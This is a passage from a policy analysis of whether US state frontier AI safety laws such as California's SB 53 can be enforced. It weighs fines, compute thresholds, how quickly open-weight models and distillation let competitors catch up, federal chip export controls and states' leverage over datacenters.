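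SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come much closer. It would have fined developers up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the cost of training that year's frontier models at around $1 billion. If all of that were compute, the maximum fine would be $100 million for a first violation, which is enough to enforce the disclosure law, and $300 million for later ones, which would enforce the audit law as well.

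SB 53's fines are so low that the law has to work through L, which depends on people finding out. Anthropic said the law means that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That argument is sensible for the published framework, but it doesn't apply to the summaries of internal risk assessments, which go to the state in confidence. A developer that submitted a poor summary would have little bad publicity to fear.

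### When several states adopt matching rules

A developer that would give up California to avoid a law might not give up both California and New York. California produces 14% of national output, New York 8% and Texas 9%, according to PPIC's *California's Economy*. If California and New York had the same sales-triggered law, M in the example would rise from $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. If Texas had it too, M would be about $3.2 billion, and even a three-month halt would cost the developer less than leaving all three markets.

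C would barely change, because a developer can write one safety framework and file it in several states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same four measures recur in American and foreign proposals, including a safety framework, its publication and an assessment of the model's risks. To avoid duplicate work, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rules then satisfies California's as well.

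Matching laws also raise R, since moving from San Francisco to Manhattan no longer lets a developer escape the rules. And each state can impose its own fine.

The benefit covers only what the laws have in common. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 and California doesn't, so a developer that objects to audits would lose only its Illinois sales by leaving. Contradictory rules would be worse, because C would rise with every new state.

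### Models that a developer never sells

Sales can trigger a law's duties in two ways. If any sale in the state brings the whole company under the law, a developer must give up M to escape the duties, even for models it uses only internally. If the duties begin only when the developer sells a particular model, it can escape them by keeping that model for its own staff, giving up only the profit from selling that model in the state.

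Giving up sales may be a small sacrifice if the model is valuable enough inside the company. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Anthropic also said in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reports. TheZvi reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If a developer believed this, it could earn more by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling it. A rule that takes effect when a developer sells a model is therefore weakest for the models whose internal use matters most.

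A law that applies wherever a developer's staff work avoids this problem, but the developer has reason to move if complying costs more than R. For a laboratory with investors and no customers, M is zero, so avoiding the law costs only R.

### Motives other than profit

Developers also care about goodwill and hiring. Some researchers would refuse to work for a company that openly broke a safety law, and others might resent having to move so that their employer could avoid one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects as well as those of its shareholders.

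C may also change quickly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents, which would make many of these duties cheaper.

Some developers may even want a rule if it also binds their competitors. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so the company will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires. But TheZvi notes that Anthropic won't slow down alone for long-term safety and wants the whole industry to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Rozen (2026) in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

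In the example, about a third of the cost of a halt comes from competitors catching up. That third would disappear if the order stopped them too. But California can stop only the competitors within its reach, so a developer that wants everyone to slow down has good reason to prefer a federal law.

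## How much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is public?

The biggest ideas behind frontier models are in published papers, and anyone can download a model that performs about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. But the leading developers keep most of their newer methods secret, and a team can't learn from papers alone how to run a very large training job. So sceptics of state regulation are roughly half right when they say competitors know nearly everything because the methods are public. This matters because a developer that halts a training run loses more if its competitors can catch up quickly, and how quickly they can do so depends partly on what they already know.

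### What developers publish and what they keep

A published paper gives competitors the idea behind a method but usually leaves out the training data, the exact settings and the failed experiments. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) say that leading developers now publish much less because of competition and worries about misuse. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 included almost none of this information.

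Companies even withhold how much compute they use. Epoch AI lists training compute for two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. It has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. This is a problem for regulators because outsiders often can't tell which models have passed the state laws' compute threshold.

DeepSeek publishes much more. Anyone can download its models, and its papers explain many of its methods, including multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimisation. The first reduces the memory a model needs while running. The second trains a model to reason by comparing several of its answers to the same question. Richer competitors can use these methods too, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature.

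People who have a model's weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model. But the weights don't include the data and code used to train it, so these people may still be unable to make the next model.

Unpublished methods eventually spread. Pilz and colleagues list leaks, independent invention and employees changing companies as routes. Sometimes competitors only need to know that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

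Practical skill is harder to copy. Pilz and colleagues warn that a large amount of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Spreading a training run over more chips creates bottlenecks that waste part of their capacity, and people can only learn to fix this by working on very large clusters, which few organisations have. Developers also need a lot of trial and error to find out which methods still work on bigger models. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if papers and rumours were enough.

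### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of how fast this knowledge spreads. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

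"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate it, since testers who want to keep their questions private may run Chinese models through outside providers that serve them badly.

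The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one dangerous skill instead of general ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

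The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than well-protected real ones. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

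A more serious limit is that GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026. That month, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and open-weight developers may need longer to match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber.

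These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has risen slightly from three months in October 2025, while AISI's has fallen. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* sensibly explains this as a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The history fits this explanation. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

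About half a year is a reasonable working figure, but it applies to a few well-funded companies with experienced staff. A newcomer with the same papers would take much longer. The figure also depends on those companies continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, and AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Models with released weights can already do damage. Epoch AI used one of them, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

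### Learning from a competitor's answers

A company can also learn from a competitor's model without hiring anyone or seeing the weights. It can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek's early reasoning model, R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

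How well distillation works depends on how broad a set of abilities the copier wants. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, against R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 62.1% against 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 83.9% on the mathematics but only 33.8% on the science.

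The open-weight and Chinese developers that Epoch studied often have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation narrows that gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A developer still has to do a lot of training by trial and error to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks.

A US state can do little about distillation. The questions and answers travel as ordinary customer traffic, and the developer can spot a suspicious customer much more easily than any official can. The developer could prevent distillation altogether by keeping its best model internal. That would slow the spread of the capability, but it would also remove the outside scrutiny that a release brings.

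### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves every year, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. Researchers disagree a lot about the rate, partly because they measure different things.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3x a year, meaning that each year a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same performance. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records a 2025 guess of about 4x by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

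Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x. They put 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

C = k × log(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

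Estimates of k, the yearly improvement factor, vary widely. The estimate is 4x using one Llama family alone and 20x using another, and the full range runs from 1x (no improvement) to 50x. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure misses one of the main ways followers catch up.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, measures catching up directly. It tracks how the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. The author expects a 20x decline over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

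The method is very noisy. One level gives about 2x a year and another about 30,000x. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, inflated the estimate because almost any successor looks efficient beside them. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. But the commenter agreed that 3x a year is too low for catching up. A state that wants to know how soon others can copy a capability should use a catch-up rate.

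Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the rate of improvement that range from 1.1x to 300x. Its author gives 10x as a best guess and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers pay billions for training data and seldom share it, so improvement can be fast without being available to everyone.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

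California's threshold stays at 10^26 operations while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Suppose a capability takes exactly 10^26 operations to reach today and each rate in the table holds steady.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
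| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even if the compute needed for the capability falls only threefold a year, a developer that reaches it a year late can stay well under the threshold. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching the capability about 18-fold in two years.

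Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took slightly less than a tenth of the threshold. If those estimates are right, the law doesn't treat either as a frontier model, even though open-weight models are only months behind the leaders.

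The threshold may not cover every leading model either. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is also below the threshold. A fixed threshold will keep covering the newest models only if developers keep training them with more compute. Epoch AI observes that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. At 10^25 operations, the law would cover GPT-4, a 2023 model that Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25, but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which took a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 20 points higher. When California's Department of Technology advises on the definition, it could suggest testing capabilities directly, but the state would then need another way to decide which models to test.

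### Who gets there first

The largest developers also benefit from falling compute requirements. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where a given capability gets cheaper and more people can build it, from a performance effect, where a developer can build a more capable model on the same budget. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 almost anyone could afford to match the 2017 result, while a company with a large budget could use the same improvements to build something new.

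In their model, the biggest investor reaches a new capability first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the biggest investor has more advanced capabilities. They think the real gap is wider than in the model because the leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep their discoveries secret.

Even published methods can favour developers with the most compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training to methods that save proportionally more compute at larger scales. In the group's experiments, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The Transformer paper has been public since 2017, but a company with a huge datacenter benefits far more from it than a university does. The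 experiments used far less compute than frontier training, so the size of the advantage at 10^26 operations is uncertain.

The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where there is little room left to improve. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and everyone else could catch up. A lead is also less useful where attacking is easier than defending. For example, an older model might be good enough to help someone design a toxin that even a better model can't find a cure for.

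Public knowledge therefore weakens a state's control over who can eventually develop a capability more than its control over who develops it first. The first developers will probably be among the few companies with the largest budgets, several of which are in California. A state can require them to test for dangerous capabilities and give warning, so that others have time to prepare. It has no comparable control over companies that later develop the same capabilities with a fraction of the compute.

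The time to prepare may be short. If a developer releases a model soon after assessing it, the quarterly summary SB 53 requires could arrive after most of a four-month lead has gone. A developer that stopped training for four months would also lose its average lead over open-weight developers if they kept up their recent pace, and some of those catching up would be under the law's compute threshold.

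## Who controls the chips and the datacenters?

AI companies still need chips even when the algorithms are public, and a few governments can decide who gets them. The US government has the most power over chips, while governments where datacenters are located have power over land, electricity and water. California has little of either kind of power, even though Nvidia designs its chips there.

### How a chip reaches a datacenter

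Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs AI chips and sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. The processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Finally, a company such as Oracle or Microsoft installs the chips in a datacenter, often to rent them out.

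| Step | Main companies | Home | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Over 90% of datacenter GPUs (2021–23) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All of it |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Most of it |

The dated shares come from Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia's share covers only GPUs, the type of chip it sells, and Google and Amazon now fill many of their datacenters with chips they designed themselves. The five datacenters with the most computing power in Epoch AI's directory together have the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100s. If each site uses its owner's usual chips, Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of that. But TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so manufacturing is still concentrated.

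### The case for governing AI through compute

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through compute. They argued that large amounts of compute are easy to detect, that an owner can keep others from using a chip, and that officials can count chips and measure their speed. A government also has only a few suppliers to deal with, and a buyer who loses access to one can't quickly find another, because EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

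They also argued that governments need to act before a model is finished, because training takes far more compute than running one copy and is much harder to hide.

The paper lists several weaknesses in its own proposal. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, some dangerous specialised models never needed much, and controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

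There is plenty of evidence of smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made a different objection to export controls, that they hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. This is a serious long-run argument, because control over the supply chain matters much less once a country has its own, though Huang also had an obvious commercial interest in making it.

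### How US law follows a chip abroad

The United States can control chips that never enter its territory. Its foreign direct product rule treats some foreign-made goods as American because they were made with American technology. The government used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in 2022.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The rule works roughly as follows:

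1. TSMC looks at how it makes the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if major equipment in the factory is. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment.
2. TSMC checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list.
3. It checks where the chip is going and who is buying it, including where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.
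4. If the chip and the buyer both fall under the rule, TSMC needs a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).
5. If TSMC ships the chip without one, the US government can penalise it and restrict its access to American technology.

Making chips does not by itself give TSMC a legal duty to the United States. American export controls still have force over the company because it can't run its most advanced factories without American suppliers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can also control their own companies' exports, so American controls work best when those governments cooperate.

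California has no comparable rule, and a chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a datacenter in Malaysia without passing through the state. If California tried to stop Nvidia from selling to an AI developer that ignored the state's safety law, it would be regulating interstate and foreign trade, where a state's constitutional position is weakest.

### What Washington controls in late 2026

The United States loosened its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026 and made it much stricter in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse licenses for certain chips, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United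 States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country.

Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy this way, and the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

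Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes guidance confirming that a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. Chinese companies could still rent chips in somebody else's datacenter. In 2026, BIS moved to restrict this too, with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

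Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a datacenter anywhere in the world will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

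If the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, a company using 750 H100s would need a little over five years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law. It would need under four months to match the computing that Epoch estimates went into training Kimi K2.5, though it would also need compute for experiments. The limit would therefore stop a Chinese company from training the largest models on rented American chips, but it might not stop the company from training a fairly good model.

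The rule reaches quite far in other respects:

- It can apply to chips that a foreign datacenter installed years ago, if the datacenter starts renting them to restricted companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- It covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies. If a datacenter refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier has to presume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
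- It covers American parts inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value. Datacenters already over the limit have 90 days to get a license, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS fears diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States can avoid these requirements by filing reports, which Katten says are monthly. An American AI company could thus still put its own chips in Malaysia, with the federal government's knowledge. The rule also restores license requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE, so the government can affect how quickly Stargate UAE grows.

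BIS may not have the legal authority for all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, and that it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. Nvidia now supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the rule, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

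Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, though none was law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would extend controls on chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US rules abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or account for them.

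A location check can use the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which sends back a reply that proves its identity. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November, the company announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use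 its tracking software, which already covers over 100,000 processors. That is a useful start, but many individual datacenters have more computing power than 100,000 H100s.

Infobae notes that the act would show where a chip is but wouldn't let anyone turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a license before it connected. A government that could withhold that license would have real power over training. The US government uses its control over chips mainly to keep them from China, and the export rules don't govern how American developers test models or when they must stop training.

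### Why large datacenters are hard to hide

A datacenter with hundreds of thousands of chips needs a large site, heavy power lines and extensive cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the biggest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellites can photograph them throughout construction.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find these sites and estimate their size. They start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse. Local permits provide more detail. For example, backup diesel generators pollute the air, so the operator normally needs an air permit, which may list the number of generators and their capacity.

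The cooling units are especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power available for computing. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch then estimates computing capacity from the power and what it knows about the owner's chips, which adds more uncertainty when the type of chip isn't public.

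Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The table applies that margin to four of the largest sites.

| Datacenter | Host state | Owner of the hardware | Estimated power for computing equipment | Likely range | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 740–1,450 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 680–1,320 MW | 1,112,000 |
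| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 450–890 MW | 769,000 |

The ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research company that also uses satellite images, ranks New Carlisle fourth. The margin of error is probably too wide for Abilene, where Epoch could compare six sources.

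Some sites are much harder to measure. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first misidentified the type of cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was far too high. Developers could also hide chips underground, but this would cost a lot more, and Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

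The bigger gap is in coverage. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. Satellites are good at finding the giant datacenters that frontier developers want, but they can't give a regulator a complete list of places where someone could train a model.

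### What a host state can do

The four sites in the table are in Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Georgia. None is in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. The host states have more direct power over the buildings, because a datacenter needs permission to build, connect to the grid, use water and pollute the air. They can also take away tax breaks.

Texas showed how strong these powers are on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every datacenter waiting for a connection. Approvals stopped in the meantime. POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that the queue for large connections had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it from datacenters. The queue was more than five times the grid's record demand, though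 developers often apply for more sites than they build.

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose their financing, owners, tax incentives, and expected use of power and water, among other things. Some had ignored an earlier state survey on water and power. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that this time Abbott said any project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", and 95% of the projects answered. ERCOT later asked developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers. This was voluntary, and by early December only six had indicated that they would be open to it.

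A state that controls the grid connection can get developers to disclose information they'd rather withhold. Delaying a project can also cost its owner far more than a typical fine. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $12 billion to build, excluding chips. If the owner's cost of capital is 10% a year, leaving the finished building without power for a month costs about $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

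Developers could avoid the pause by building in one of about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, or by generating their own power without a grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But gas turbines need air permits, and in September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for datacenters. The agency's automated system still cleared some construction permits, so the agency shut it down and went back to paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

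FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that reviews of environmental permits resumed in November and that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion datacenter. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December. The restrictions may return, because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November's election, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

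New York went further than Texas on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year ban on new datacenters of 50 megawatts or more. According to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), the state's environmental department will withhold discretionary permits unless it had already deemed the application complete. Hochul can lift the ban early, once the state has finished its environmental standards. Maine's legislature passed a similar freeze in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. Data Center Watch, in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), counts fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict datacenters, although most of the limits in force are local.

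New York also has a frontier AI law, but its moratorium on large datacenters does little to help enforce that law. The order concerns electricity bills, water and pollution, and it applies to new buildings. It doesn't affect a developer that trains in Indiana. By keeping large datacenters out, New York also gives up the power it would have had from hosting them. Digital Realty, a datacenter operator, told Reuters that the order would probably push investment to other states.

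Once a datacenter is running, its host state can no longer refuse to connect it but keeps some leverage. Under a 2025 Texas law, SB 6, when a power shortage forces utilities to disconnect customers, they must cut power to non-critical large users connected after 2025. The law is meant to keep the grid reliable, and using it to stop a dangerous training run would be a misuse. A host state that wanted the authority to do that would need a new law, which could face the same constitutional and federal objections as California's.

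Texas also has reasons not to use its power this way. It gives datacenter developers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and Abbott had called the state the centre of American AI less than a year before the pause. His audit covered the grid, money, water and neighbours. A legislature could add questions about AI training, but nobody in the dispute seems to have asked for them.

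### What a building doesn't reveal

An official who knows exactly where a datacenter is may still not know what is being trained there. Epoch AI says it often doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are secret. Even the chips' own records would be hard to interpret because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, a chip receives only a sequence of very basic instructions, with no label showing that they belong to a new model.

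A large training run can also be short. If all the chips at Abilene ran at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed, they would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. From above, the building would look much the same during the run as it did when the chips were processing customers' queries.

To find out what happens inside, a regulator would need reports from both the developer and the company that owns the machines:

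- The developer would report each planned run above a certain size, including the expected number of operations, the dates, the datacenters and the company responsible for the model.
- The owner would report which customers rent large amounts of compute, who controls those customers and how many chip-hours they use.

The regulator could then compare them. At the same 40% speed, 10^26 operations take about 35 million H100-hours, so a customer that rented 5 million hours couldn't have done such a run there. One that rented 50 million might have, or might just have been serving a popular chatbot. Network traffic can help tell these apart, because a model serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training run usually reads data stored nearby. Sastry and colleagues also suggest having chips keep secure logs that a developer could show to inspectors, but that technology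 still needed a lot of work when they wrote.

A 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government before large training runs and companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the size or location of their training runs.

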